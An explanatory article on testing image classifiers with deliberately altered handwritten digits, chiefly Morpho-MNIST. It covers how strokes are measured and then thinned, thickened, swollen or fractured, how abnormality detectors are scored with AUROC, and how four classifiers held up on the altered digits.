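# Testing predictive models on deliberately altered shapes: robustness and abnormality detection beyond the training distribution

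## Background: held-out tests, altered inputs and abnormal inputs

A predictive model is a computer program that takes an input, such as an image, and returns an answer, such as the name of what the image shows. Its builders adjust the program until its answers fit examples with known answers, rather than writing its rules by hand. They then usually check it on more examples of the same kind. In a test on deliberately altered shapes, an evaluator instead takes inputs with known answers, changes the shapes in them by a known operation and amount, and records the model's response. The right response is either an unchanged answer or a warning that the input is abnormal, depending on what the model is for.

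*Morpho-MNIST* (Castro, Tan and colleagues, 2019) is the most complete small example of such a test. It thins, thickens, swells or fractures images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection that machine-learning researchers have used as a standard exercise since the 1990s.

### Training and the held-out test

Each MNIST image shows one digit from 0 to 9, so there are ten classes. The image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, which a program handles as a list of 784 brightness values. The standard version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

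LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) give the usual account of training in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*. The model computes a function of the image and a set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the correct label, and training looks for parameter values that make the average loss over the training images small. To make a prediction, the model applies the same function to a new image with the parameters fixed.

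A low error on the training images is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones, since a program that merely stored all 60,000 images with their labels would make no mistakes on them. Researchers therefore use a held-out test, which evaluates the model on examples from the same source as the training data that were not used in training. LeNet-5, the best-known network in the 1998 paper, misclassified 0.35% of its training digits and 0.95% of the test digits. Only the second figure estimates how often the network would misclassify further digits from that source.

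With 10,000 test images, MNIST gives a fairly tight estimate of a classifier's error rate. For an error rate ν measured on n independent examples, the usual 95% interval is about ν ± 2√(ν(1−ν)/n), which for a 1% error rate on MNIST is 1% ± 0.2%. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, point out that this interval is strictly valid only if the test set is used once, and hundreds of publications have used this one. They reconstructed 50,000 test digits that the makers of MNIST had never distributed and tested familiar classifiers on them. A variant of LeNet-5 had 0.82% error on the official test digits and 1.08% on the recovered ones. The published error rates were slightly off, but the ranking of classifiers remained broadly reliable.

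MNIST has also become too easy. According to the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the best models classify all but a few pathological test images correctly. Another held-out test on these digits can hardly distinguish between two good models.

### Four kinds of classifier

A classifier is a model that outputs a class. Castro and colleagues tested four kinds from the 1998 comparison on their altered digits.

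The k-nearest-neighbours method stores every training image and involves no real training beyond that. To classify a new image, it finds the k stored images with the closest pixel values and uses their classes to predict the new image's class. Castro and colleagues used k = 5.

A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The polynomial version uses products of pixel values as well as the values themselves, so its boundary can be curved.

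A fully connected network, also called a multilayer perceptron, passes the pixels through successive layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer. The network doesn't use the layout of the image, so shuffling the 784 pixels into another fixed order before training would not make it perform worse.

In a convolutional network such as LeNet-5, each early unit receives only a small patch of the image (5 by 5 pixels in LeNet-5), and units at different positions share the same weights. The network therefore responds to a corner or a stroke end the same way wherever it appears. Later layers combine these local features and keep only their approximate positions.

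On ordinary held-out MNIST digits, LeCun and colleagues reported error rates of 5.0% for nearest neighbours, about 3% for a fully connected network with two hidden layers, 1.4% for a standard support vector machine and 0.95% for LeNet-5. These error rates do not measure robustness to altered digits. Nearest neighbours depends on the overall pixel difference between two images, while a convolutional network uses small local features, so a swelling that alters a dozen pixels could easily affect the two to different degrees.

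### Distribution shift and perturbation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a digit-reading competition in which the training digits came from paid census workers and the test digits from high-school students. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues report in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that many competitors had error rates under 1% on digits they had set aside from the training data, but did much worse on the students' digits. MNIST, the most familiar held-out test in the field, was created to remove this difficulty. Its makers pooled the two groups of writers and divided them again, so that training and test digits would follow the same distribution.

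That difficulty is called distribution shift, which means any difference between the distribution of the training inputs and that of the inputs met later. "Distribution" here means how often each possible input turns up. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term more broadly and also includes cases in which the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. The narrower sense is enough for altered shapes, because the evaluator changes only the images.

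The students' digits presumably differed from the census workers' in many ways at once, so the competition scores could not show which differences hurt performance. A perturbation avoids this problem because it is a deliberate change to an input, made by a known operation with known settings. The setting that controls its strength, such as the radius of a swelling, is called its severity. The evaluator can compare the model's response to the same digit before and after the change.

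Tests on altered inputs are limited because the evaluator chooses the perturbations, and real conditions may produce different ones. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which collects photographs of objects in unusual shapes and settings, argues that results on artificial corruptions carry over to real conditions only to a limited degree, and that changes of object shape are among the harder ones to simulate.

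They also point out that data can only be out of distribution relative to a reference set of training data, so whether a thickened digit counts as a shifted input depends on what the model was trained on. LeCun and colleagues added 540,000 shifted, squeezed, rescaled and sheared copies of digits to their 60,000 training images, and the held-out error of LeNet-5 fell from 0.95% to 0.8%. A sheared digit is ordinary input for a network trained this way, but it could expose a weakness in a network trained only on upright digits.

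### Where Morpho-MNIST came from

Most of the Morpho-MNIST authors worked in a biomedical image analysis group at Imperial College London, so they took inspiration for the perturbations from "natural and pathological variability in medical images". Thinning and thickening alter the whole digit and presumably stand for the variation found among healthy people. Swellings and fractures alter one or a few places on a stroke, and Castro and colleagues compare finding them with finding lesions in medical scans.

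There are three sets of images. PLAIN contains only unaltered digits. GLOBAL contains equal parts unaltered, thinned and thickened digits, and LOCAL contains equal parts unaltered, swollen and fractured digits.

Digits suit the purpose because they are simple shapes, and a program can measure attributes such as stroke thickness from the image. They are still not trivial, because a small change in shape alters many pixels together and a model has to infer the shape from those pixels.

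Castro and colleagues mainly wanted a way to measure whether models that learn without labels, including models that generate images, had picked up factors such as thickness and slant. They present the prediction experiments as case studies, with simple versions of each classifier. The results are better evidence of how such a test works than of which classifier to use.

### Keeping the answer or raising an alarm

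A change to an input is harmless if the correct answer stays the same and no alarm is wanted. For example, a model that reads postcodes should recognise a 3 however thick its stroke, and an alarm about the thickness would waste someone's time. An abnormal input is one that departs from what someone has defined as normal and that the model should flag. Suppose the digit stands for a scan and a break in its stroke stands for a lesion. The user wants to know about the break, so a model that returns only "3" has missed it.

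The same alteration can require different responses in different tests. In one experiment, Castro and colleagues let swollen and fractured digits keep their labels because people can still read them easily, and a classifier that misreads them is scored as wrong. In another, the correct output for the same kind of image is "perturbed". They also leave thinned and thickened digits out of their abnormality-detection task because most of these look like plausible handwriting, but in a separate experiment they train on digits with strokes under 3 pixels thick and treat thicker ones as outliers.

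The evaluator therefore has to decide which inputs count as abnormal, because this can't be determined from the images alone. *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* (2022) gives the example of two companies that look for anomalies in images of cars, one interested in new car models and the other in unusual driving. An unfamiliar model driven normally is an anomaly for the first company but not for the second. The same problem arises in reading handwriting. Software that cuts a line of handwriting into separate characters sometimes slices a 4 in half, and in their 1998 paper on digit reading, LeCun and colleagues asked whether the right half should be labelled "1" or "non-character". Either label can be correct, depending on what the reader of the output needs.

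An evaluator cannot reasonably call a fracture harmless if it is so severe that nobody can tell an 8 from a 3, because the image no longer has an agreed answer. A single system can be expected both to recognise an altered input and to flag it as abnormal. For example, a hospital could reasonably want a system to identify the organ in a scan and also flag the lesion in it. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) argue in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that models need to generalise to some shifted inputs and reject others.

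By convention, most researchers who work on detecting unfamiliar inputs count an input as abnormal only if it belongs to none of the classes the model learned. A change of lighting, style or image quality doesn't count. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for such detectors, gives the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which a model should still recognise as a dog. But the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that some work does flag such inputs, because models often do badly on them. That seems a fair reason when a wrong answer does more harm than a needless alarm. The convention also fits the medical case poorly, because there a detector should flag a fractured 3 even though it belongs to a known class.

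### Measuring an alarm: AUROC

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is enough to evaluate a model that should keep its answer when the input is altered, but evaluating a detector of abnormal inputs takes a little more. Many detectors output an abnormality score, which is meant to be higher the less normal the input is, and the user picks a threshold above which inputs are flagged. The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that are flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more abnormal inputs but also raises more false alarms, so results at any single threshold only partly describe the detector's performance.

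The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual summary of a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that assigns scores at random has 0.5 on average.

Suppose four normal inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two abnormal inputs score 3.5 and 5. Pairing each abnormal input with each normal one gives eight pairs. The abnormal input at 5 scores higher than all four normal inputs, and the one at 3.5 scores higher than three of them. The abnormal input scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

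The area under the curve gives the same figure. The curve plots the share of abnormal inputs caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold falls. At a threshold of 4.5, the detector catches half the abnormal inputs and raises no false alarms. At 3.2, it catches both abnormal inputs but also flags one normal input in four. The curve therefore has height 0.5 until the false alarm rate reaches 0.25, and height 1 after that. The area under it is 0.5 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 0.875.

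Doubling all the scores would not change the AUROC, because only their order matters. Changing which inputs the evaluator calls normal can change it. Suppose the normal input with a score of 4 was a thickened digit 3, and the evaluator now decides that thick strokes are abnormal. The normal scores are then 1, 2 and 3, the abnormal ones are 3.5, 4 and 5, and all nine pairs are in the right order. The AUROC has risen from 0.875 to 1 with the same detector, images and scores.

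## How shapes are measured and changed

To thicken or break a digit by a known amount, a program must locate the strokes and measure their width. An MNIST image contains only brightness values, so Castro and colleagues compute the strokes from the pixels. The same computation provides measurements of each digit, such as its stroke thickness, and the information needed to alter it.

### From pixels to a skeleton

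The program first enlarges the image from 28 by 28 to 112 by 112 pixels. Strokes in MNIST are a few pixels wide, so measurements on the original grid would be inaccurate and change in coarse steps. The program calculates the new pixel values by bicubic interpolation, which fits smooth curves through neighbouring brightness values.

The enlarged image is blurry, so the program then binarises it, turning every pixel fully on or fully off. The threshold is the midpoint of each image's own brightness range (128 for most images), because a fixed threshold could erase a faintly written digit. MNIST digits are bright on a dark background, so the pixels that stay on form the digit.

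The program next computes the distance transform, which is the distance from each pixel inside the digit to the nearest point on the digit's edge. In a straight stroke, the distances are small near the two edges and rise to a ridge along the middle. The ridge is the skeleton, a thin line of points that are equally far from two or more points on the edge. Castro and colleagues treat the skeleton as an approximation of the pen tip's path.

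At this stage the program can alter the binarised image, using the skeleton and the distances to set the location and strength of the change. It then shrinks the result to 28 by 28 pixels, which restores the grey edges of an ordinary MNIST digit.

The alteration is optional, and a digit that goes through all the other steps looks almost the same as the original. An evaluator can therefore put the unaltered digits through those steps too. If only the altered digits were resized, a model might learn to recognise them by the slight blur that resizing leaves, and it would wrongly appear to be detecting swellings.

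### The five measurements

Castro and colleagues measure each digit's stroke length, stroke thickness, slant, width and height. They chose attributes that are largely independent and that a program can estimate reliably on such small images. Lengths from here on are in pixels (px) of the original 28 by 28 grid.

Stroke length is the length of the skeleton. The program adds up the distances between neighbouring skeleton pixels, counting each pair once. Counting pixels instead would underestimate the length of diagonal strokes. For example, if a horizontal run and a diagonal run each contain 11 pixels, the horizontal run is 10 pixels long from first pixel to last, and the diagonal run is about 14.

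Stroke thickness is twice the average of the distance transform along the skeleton. A skeleton pixel is equally far from the edges on both sides, so its distance value is half the local width of the stroke. A digit with one broad and one narrow stroke gets a value between the two widths. Thickness varies a lot in MNIST, partly because writers used different pens and pressed with different force, and partly because the original scans were rescaled by different factors.

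Slant is the angle by which a digit leans to the right or left. The program finds the centre of the digit's brightness, at column ī and row j̄, and computes two sums over all pixels:

S₁₂ = Σ xᵢⱼ (i − ī)(j − j̄)  and  S₂₂ = Σ xᵢⱼ (j − j̄)²

Here xᵢⱼ is the brightness of the pixel in column i and row j. The slant is then

α = arctan(−S₁₂ / S₂₂).

The ratio S₁₂/S₂₂ is the average sideways shift of the digit per row. Row numbers increase down the image, so when a digit leans to the right, its column numbers decrease as the row numbers increase, and S₁₂ is negative. The minus sign in the formula makes the angle positive in this case. If a stroke moves 0.25 px to the right for every pixel it rises, the ratio is −0.25 and the slant is arctan(0.25), or about 14 degrees.

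This angle describes a shear, in which each row slides sideways and stays horizontal. A rotation would also tilt the rows, and its angle has a different formula. Shear describes slanted handwriting better than rotation does, and digit-reading software commonly removes the shear before classification so that digits of the same class look more alike.

To measure width and height, the program fits a parallelogram around the digit, with horizontal top and bottom edges and sides that lean at the angle α. An upright box would be too wide for a slanted digit, so the width would partly measure the slant again. The program places the edges so that 1% of the digit's brightness falls outside each one. Height varies little because the makers of MNIST scaled the digits to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box. The exceptions are mostly digits that were wider than they were tall.

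Castro and colleagues also ran the same program on USPS, an older collection of handwritten digits on a 16 by 16 grid, so the method is not specific to MNIST. They left out slant because the makers of USPS had already straightened the digits to within about one degree. The measurements assume that the image looks roughly like a written character. For example, a shapeless blur still has a width and a height, but its stroke length is meaningless.

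### Thinning and thickening

The program thickens a digit by dilation, which turns on every pixel within a distance r of the binarised digit. It thins a digit by erosion, which turns off every pixel of the digit within r of the background.

The radius r is proportional to the digit's measured thickness θ. A fixed radius would barely change a bold digit and could erase a fine one. Castro and colleagues chose the proportions so that thickening increases the thickness by about 100% and thinning reduces it by about 70%. Both edges of a stroke move by r, which changes the thickness by 2r, so r is 0.5θ for thickening and 0.35θ for thinning. A 4 px stroke becomes about 8 px wide when thickened and about 1.2 px wide when thinned.

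Thickening also makes the digit somewhat taller and wider, because it pushes out the ends and outer edges of the strokes. It can fill small gaps as well. For example, with r = 2 px, a loop with an opening 3 px wide closes completely. Thinning removes any part of a stroke narrower than 2r, which is 70% of the digit's average thickness, so it could break an uneven stroke at a narrow point.

Thinning can change brightness as well as shape. A 2 px stroke shrinks to 0.6 px, which is less than one pixel on the final grid, so the program can only draw it as a grey line. If a classifier does badly on such a digit, the cause may be the line's faintness as much as its thinness. To separate the two, an evaluator could also test digits of normal thickness at reduced brightness.

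### Swelling

A swelling enlarges one place on a stroke and leaves the rest of the image alone. The program picks a random skeleton pixel as the centre **r**₀ and warps the pixels within a radius R of it. For a pixel at position **r**, Castro and colleagues give the rule

**r** ↦ **r**₀ + (**r** − **r**₀) (‖**r** − **r**₀‖ / R)^(γ−1),

where γ is the strength of the change and has to be greater than 1. The direction from the centre stays the same and only the distance changes. If d is the old distance, the new one is R(d/R)^γ. At d = R the rule gives R again, so the warped disc joins the rest of the image without a break.

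According to the Morpho-MNIST paper, the strength is γ = 7 and the radius is R = 3√θ/2. For a stroke with θ = 4 px, the radius is 3 × 2/2 = 3 px. The rule moves a point 2.7 px from the centre, which is 0.9 of the radius, to 3 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 1.4 px from the centre. A point halfway to the rim, at 1.5 px, moves to about 0.02 px.

All of these points move inwards, even though the result is a swelling, because image software usually works backwards. For each output pixel, the program looks up which input position to copy. If it instead moved each input pixel to its new place, some output pixels would receive no value and others several. The documentation of scikit-image, an image-processing library for Python, calls this a reverse mapping. To shift an image 50 pixels to the left, the user supplies a function that adds 50 to the horizontal coordinate.

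If the swelling rule works in this way, the output pixel 2.7 px from the centre copies the input at 1.4 px. The centre lies in the middle of a 4 px stroke, so the input at 1.4 px is inside the stroke and the output pixel becomes part of the digit. The edge of the stroke moves from 2 px to the distance d where 3(d/3)⁷ = 2, which is about 2.8 px, making the stroke about 5.7 px thick there.

The published formula does not specify the direction of the mapping, but the name of the operation fits only the reverse direction. If the program moved the pixels forwards by the same rule, an edge 2 px from the centre would move to 3 × (2/3)⁷ ≈ 0.18 px from it. The stroke would narrow to about a third of a pixel there and look broken. Anyone reimplementing this perturbation should first check the direction on a single digit, because a mistake would produce images labelled "swollen" that look close to fractured.

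The radius grows with the square root of the thickness. Castro and colleagues explain that a radius in direct proportion to thickness would not have given noticeable but moderate swellings across the whole range of digits. With their rule, thin strokes swell more in relative terms, as these values calculated from the formula show:

| Thickness before (px) | Radius R (px) | Thickness at the swelling (px) | Increase |
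|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 90% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 42% |
| 6 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 19% |

At a thickness of 9 px, the radius would be 4.5 px, half the stroke's thickness, and the swelling would have no visible effect. Few ordinary digits can be close to that thick, but someone who swelled digits after thickening them would run into this limit.

To make a series of increasingly severe swellings, an evaluator should increase the radius R rather than the strength γ. Under the formula, the swollen edge can never pass R, and for a 4 px stroke it already reaches 2.8 of the possible 3 px at γ = 7. Raising the strength further would hardly change the image.

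### Fractures

Castro and colleagues define a fracture as a break in a pen stroke. The program picks a random point on the skeleton, finds the stroke's direction there, and uses a round brush to draw a line across the stroke in the background color.

The program places each fracture at least 2 px from the tips and forks of strokes, because a cut near a tip would only shorten the stroke and a cut near a fork could separate several strokes at once. It identifies tips as skeleton pixels with one neighbour and forks as skeleton pixels with more than two.

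The cut also has to go across the stroke, since a cut along it would leave the stroke connected. To find the stroke's direction, the program computes the same kind of sums as for slant, using the skeleton pixels in a 5 by 5 px window around the chosen point. The distance transform gives the stroke's width at that point, which sets the length of the cut. The program adds 0.5 px at each end in case the width is slightly underestimated, so a 4 px stroke gets a cut about 5 px long. Each cut is 1.5 px thick.

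Every fractured digit in the released data has three such cuts, because people often lift the pen while writing and a single cut often looks just like a natural gap between two strokes. For example, the top bar of a 5 often stands apart from the rest of the digit. If one cut were enough for the label "perturbed", some digits with that label would look the same as normal ones, and no detector could tell them apart. Three gaps in one digit are much less likely to be natural.

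Castro and colleagues judged these settings "detectable but not too obvious" from looking at the results. They released digits at only one severity for each of the four changes, so measuring how a model's errors grow with severity requires running the program again with other settings.

### Random displacement fields

The digit changes rely on a skeleton. Many images, such as a photograph of a dog or a scan of a liver, have no useful skeleton because they aren't made of strokes. An evaluator can instead warp the whole image, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet.

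The simplest way to change a shape in an image is to draw a random displacement for every pixel, which sets how far away and in which direction the pixel gets its new value. Unrelated displacements at neighbouring pixels would turn the picture into noise, so the program smooths them first. The source code of Kornia, a computer vision library, blurs a field of random numbers with a Gaussian filter of width sigma, multiplies the result by a factor alpha, and uses it to warp the image. A larger sigma makes larger regions move together, and a larger alpha moves them further.

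This method is called elastic distortion or elastic deformation. PyTorch Connectomics' *Source code for connectomics.data.augmentation.warp* credits it to a 2003 paper by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt about neural networks that read documents. Researchers have mostly used it to produce extra training examples. In 2007, Loosli, Canu and Bottou used it to make Infinite MNIST, a practically endless supply of warped MNIST digits.

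A smoothed displacement field can still fold the image. If two points are 10 pixels apart and each moves 6 pixels towards the other, they pass each other, and the part of the image between them ends up reversed or covered. When the random arrows sit on a coarse grid, folding becomes possible once the displacement exceeds half the grid spacing, according to a rule of thumb in the documentation of TorchIO, a library for medical images. In its example, the grid points are 51.2 mm apart in two directions, so the limit in those directions is 25.6 mm, and the software issues a warning above it.

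Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, worked out the limits in more detail. "Diffeomorphism" is the mathematical name for a smooth invertible deformation, which is a warp without tears or folds that can be undone exactly. They treat the image as a square with sides of length 1 and build the horizontal displacement at the point (u, v) from sine waves:

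τ(u, v) = Σ Cᵢⱼ sin(iπu) sin(jπv), summed over i² + j² ≤ c².

The horizontal displacement is a sum of sine waves with random coefficients Cᵢⱼ. Each Cᵢⱼ has mean zero and variance T/(i² + j²), so T controls the size of the displacement. The cutoff c limits how fine the waves can be. The vertical displacement has the same form, with separate random coefficients. All the sines are zero at the edge of the picture, so the border stays in place.

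If T is too large, the map is no longer one-to-one, and a connected region of the picture can break into several pieces. T has to stay well below 8/(π³c²) to avoid this. If T is too small, the displacement is much less than a pixel, and the result depends mainly on how the software interpolates. For large c, the typical displacement at the centre of an image n pixels wide is about √((π/4) n² T ln c) pixels.

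These formulas allow only a narrow range of T on a small image. With n = 28 and c = 10, a displacement of one pixel needs T ≈ 0.0007, while T has to stay well below 0.0026. On a photograph 320 pixels wide, a one-pixel displacement needs only T ≈ 0.000005, and the upper limit is the same. An evaluator applying fine-grained warps to MNIST digits therefore has to choose between changes that are hardly visible and changes that may tear the digit.

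### Flowing along a velocity field

There is a way to make large deformations without folds. The program draws a random velocity for every position and lets the points of the shape drift along, each one taking on the velocity of whatever place it has reached. Widmer, Cotin and colleagues (2026), in *HyperShape*, use this to generate shapes for testing models that predict how soft materials deform. If φ(x, t) is the position at time t of the point that started at x, and v is the velocity field, then

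dφ/dt = v(φ), with φ(x, 0) = x,

and the deformation takes each point x to φ(x, 1).

If the velocity field is smooth, only one path passes through each position at any given time, so two points that start in different places can never meet. Running the flow backward returns every point to where it started, so the deformation is invertible however strong it is.

A one-dimensional example shows how a flow differs from a single jump. Let the velocity at position x be −2x, so that every point moves towards zero. If each point makes a single jump of −2x, the points at 1 and −1 swap places, which is a fold. If the points flow instead, they slow down as they approach zero, and after one unit of time the point at 1 has reached e⁻² ≈ 0.14. The line has shrunk to about a seventh of its length, with its points still in order.

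A computer has to approximate the flow in small steps. Widmer and colleagues point to scaling and squaring, a method that does this with little computation. The program divides the velocity by 256, for example, to get a tiny displacement. Applying that displacement twice gives the map for two steps, applying the new map twice gives four, and after eight doublings the map covers all 256 steps. In the example above, this takes the point at 1 to 0.134, against an exact value of 0.135.

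The random velocities follow a Gaussian random field, in which the velocities at different places are normally distributed and correlated. Widmer and colleagues set the covariance between the velocities at x and y to

m² exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)).

The magnitude m sets how fast points typically move, and the length scale σ sets the distance over which they move together. The correlation between two points is 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at 3σ. A change is global if σ is about as large as the shape, because the whole shape then bends, stretches or leans. It is local if σ is much smaller, because one side can then bulge while the other has a dent, and the overall outline stays roughly the same. In both cases, m sets the severity of the change.

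Widmer and colleagues combine the two. They start from a simple shape, usually a circle or a sphere, and apply up to three deformations in a row, generally coarse ones first and finer ones later. Their main set of flat shapes uses σ = 0.2 with m = 4 and then σ = 0.1 with m = 1, in a square 2 units wide. Another set, meant to lie outside the training distribution, uses σ = 0.2 with m = 2 and then σ = 0.05 with m = 1. This set has weaker overall bends and finer details.

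A small σ still produces small changes all over the shape, whereas a Morpho-MNIST swelling affects a single place. To get one local change, an evaluator could multiply the velocities by a factor that falls smoothly to zero outside a chosen region. The Morpho-MNIST swelling has no tears or folds, but it is not quite a smooth invertible deformation because the rate of stretching jumps at the rim of the disc. On a 28 by 28 grid, this probably makes no practical difference.

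No choice of m and σ can produce a fracture. Three cuts through an unbranched stroke leave four pieces, but a smooth invertible deformation keeps every connected region in one piece because it takes neighbouring points to neighbouring points. For the same reason, it can't fill the loop of a 6, as thickening sometimes does. It can squeeze a stroke until it is too thin to show up on the pixel grid, and the image would then look fractured even though the deformation was invertible. Testing a model on breaks or holes therefore requires a separate operation that cuts or fills.

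### When a change alters the correct answer

All these methods change an image but keep its original label, so the test is valid only if that label is still correct. Invertibility doesn't guarantee this. A 2 and a 5 are both single pieces without holes, so a strong enough smooth deformation could turn a 2 into a 5. The program would still label the result as a 2 and count a prediction of 5 as an error.

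*Automatic classification of deformable shapes* (2022) adds new members to a class of curved surfaces in three dimensions by letting existing surfaces flow along random velocity fields. The flow has to stop after a moderate time for the new surfaces to count as members of the class. What counts as moderate depends on the shapes and can't be derived from the mathematics of the flow.

Another approach is to learn from the data which deformations are harmless. In *Dreaming More Data*, Hauberg, Freifeld and colleagues (2015) aligned pairs of images from the same class and recorded the smooth deformation that maps one to the other. They then fitted a separate statistical model of these deformations for each class and drew new ones from it. Separate models make sense for digits because the same change can be harmless for one class and not for another. Bending the top of a 1 to the left can turn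 it into a 7, but a 3 bent the same way is still a 3. They wanted more training data, and networks trained on it did significantly better than networks trained with hand-picked changes. The method seems less suitable for a robustness test, since it imitates variation that the training data already contain.

The four Morpho-MNIST changes can alter the class of a digit too. Thickening can close the lower curve of a 5 so that it looks like a 6, or the open top of a 4 so that it looks like a 9. A fracture can open the loop of a 9. The settings are meant to keep such cases rare. If a model's task is to estimate a digit's stroke thickness rather than its class, thickening the digit changes the correct answer, so the evaluator has to measure the altered digit again.

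For abnormality detection, the label "normal" or "perturbed" also has to be valid. Thickening a digit with 2 px strokes gives it 4 px strokes, but many people already write that way. If the thickened digit counted as abnormal, a detector would have to label two images differently even though they may be practically identical. Castro and colleagues suggest using thinned and thickened digits as extra training data instead. The same problem is the reason for making three fractures rather than one.

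A perturbation can also be too weak to justify its label. If a swelling falls on a very thick stroke and changes nothing visible, the program still labels the digit "perturbed", and a detector that calls it normal is marked wrong for a reasonable answer. The evaluator can catch many of these cases by comparing the pixels before and after the change. For thinning and thickening, it also helps to remeasure the thickness and check that it changed by the intended amount.

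People have to judge whether an altered digit is still readable. Castro and colleagues show many swollen and fractured digits that do look readable, but they report no experiment with readers. Such an experiment matters because the classifiers lose only a few percentage points of accuracy on these digits. If people also misread 2% of the altered digits, a good part of some of those losses would come from wrong labels.

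In a simple reader test, several people would look at altered and unaltered digits in random order, without labels, and type the digit they see or answer that they cannot tell. They should see the final 28 by 28 pixel images, because the model receives those and a break that is obvious at 112 by 112 may be blurred at the smaller size. No one should see both versions of the same digit, since they might remember the first. The test needs unaltered digits because people misread some of those too, and only the difference between the two error rates is due to the perturbation.

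The number of images has to be fairly large, because even if readers make no mistakes on 300 altered digits, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. Reporting the results by class and by severity would also be useful, because an average could hide, for example, that most of the unreadable digits are thickened 5s. The evaluator could then set the maximum severity at the point where readers begin to do noticeably worse than on unaltered digits.

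For abnormality detection, readers would need to judge separately whether anything looks wrong with the digit. They may recognise a fractured 3 immediately and still notice the breaks, or they may take the breaks for a bad pen. In a medical application, the readers should be specialists who know what a healthy organ looks like.

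## Measuring how predictions hold up on altered shapes

Castro and colleagues measured the accuracy of their four classifiers on plain and altered digits. Which classifier looks most robust depends partly on how one interprets the results.

### Training on plain digits, testing on altered ones

Castro and colleagues trained each model once, on the unaltered digits of PLAIN, then fixed its parameters and tested it on the PLAIN and LOCAL test sets. The training data contained no swollen or fractured digits. Including them would instead have tested whether a model can learn to read such digits from examples.

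The nearest-neighbours method weighted the votes of five neighbours by their ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the pixels of two images. The fully connected network had two hidden layers of 200 units, and the convolutional network was LeNet-5. The accuracies of the four classifiers were:

| Classifier | PLAIN (%) | LOCAL (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 96.25 | 95.22 | 1.03 |
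| Support vector machine | 95.71 | 92.47 | 3.24 |
| Fully connected network | 97.97 | 93.15 | 4.82 |
| Convolutional network | 98.95 | 95.33 | 3.62 |

These drops understate the effect of the alterations, because a third of the LOCAL digits are unaltered. If a model is as accurate on that third as on PLAIN, then

LOCAL accuracy = ⅓ × PLAIN accuracy + ⅔ × accuracy on altered digits.

For the convolutional network, this gives an accuracy on altered digits of (3 × 95.33 − 98.95)/2, or about 93.5%. That is 5.4 points below its PLAIN accuracy, which is also what one gets by dividing the drop of 3.62 points by ⅔. Castro and colleagues report the corrected drops. The other two columns below are arithmetic from their figures:

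| Classifier | Corrected drop (points) | Accuracy on altered digits (%) | Error rate, altered ÷ plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1.5 | 94.7 | 1.4 |
| Support vector machine | 4.9 | 90.9 | 2.1 |
| Fully connected network | 7.2 | 90.7 | 4.6 |
| Convolutional network | 5.4 | 93.5 | 6.2 |

The convolutional network has the highest accuracy on PLAIN and on the LOCAL mixture, but nearest neighbours has the highest accuracy on the altered digits alone. The network's lead on LOCAL is only 11 digits in 10,000, and it depends on how many unaltered digits the mixture contains. In LOCAL, 67% of the digits are altered, and nearest neighbours would be more accurate than the network if that share were above about 70%.

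The convolutional network comes second in accuracy on altered digits but last in the final column, because it made so few mistakes on unaltered ones. Accuracy is the more useful measure for someone who expects mostly altered digits, but someone who has hired enough staff to correct a 1% error rate would care more that the rate has risen sixfold.

### How much the differences mean

The LOCAL test set has 10,000 images, as MNIST's does, and about two-thirds of them (6,667) are altered. At that sample size, the 95% interval is about ±0.6 points for nearest neighbours and the convolutional network and ±0.8 points for the other two. These intervals include a small allowance for the correction's assumption that the unaltered third is as difficult as PLAIN as a whole. By chance it could be slightly easier or harder, which could move the results by up to about 0.3 points.

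Nearest neighbours leads the convolutional network by 1.2 points on altered digits, or about 79 digits. The interval for this difference is roughly ±0.9 points, so the lead is probably real for these particular trained models. The 0.1-point difference between the support vector machine and the fully connected network is too small to show that either is better.

The intervals don't cover variation from one training run to the next. A network starts from random parameters, so a second run produces a somewhat different network. Two runs with nearly the same accuracy on plain digits could differ more on altered ones, because nothing in the training data determines how the network should handle a broken stroke. Castro and colleagues trained each network only once, and a few more runs might have reversed the order of the top two. Training each network five or ten times and reporting the spread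 would settle this, and would take little compute on digits this small.

The support vector machine also seems to have had poor settings. It misclassified 4.3% of the plain digits, while LeCun and colleagues reported 1.4% for a standard one in 1998. Its result is therefore weak evidence about support vector machines in general.

### Do local changes leave distances alone?

Castro and colleagues suggest that nearest neighbours held up best because a swelling or fracture affects only a few pixels, so the distances between images hardly change. A rough count makes this plausible. On a stroke 4 px wide, a fracture 1.5 px thick erases about 6 pixels, three fractures erase about 18, and a swelling adds fewer than 10. Moving an upright 1 that is 20 px tall sideways by one pixel changes about 40 pixels, because it loses a column on one side and gains one on the other. Two people's ordinary 1s can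 easily differ by more than that.

A second result fits the explanation. When Castro and colleagues trained the same four methods to tell altered digits from unaltered ones, nearest neighbours was right only 65.10% of the time, compared with 97.53% for the convolutional network. If an alteration barely changes the distances, a method that uses only distances will give the same answer as before but will also fail to detect the alteration.

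But the number of changed pixels is an incomplete explanation, because the other classifiers received the same altered images. Changing 18 of 784 pixels should not change the fully connected network's weighted sums much unless those pixels have large weights, yet this network lost 7.2 points. How steeply a model's output varies with its input must also matter.

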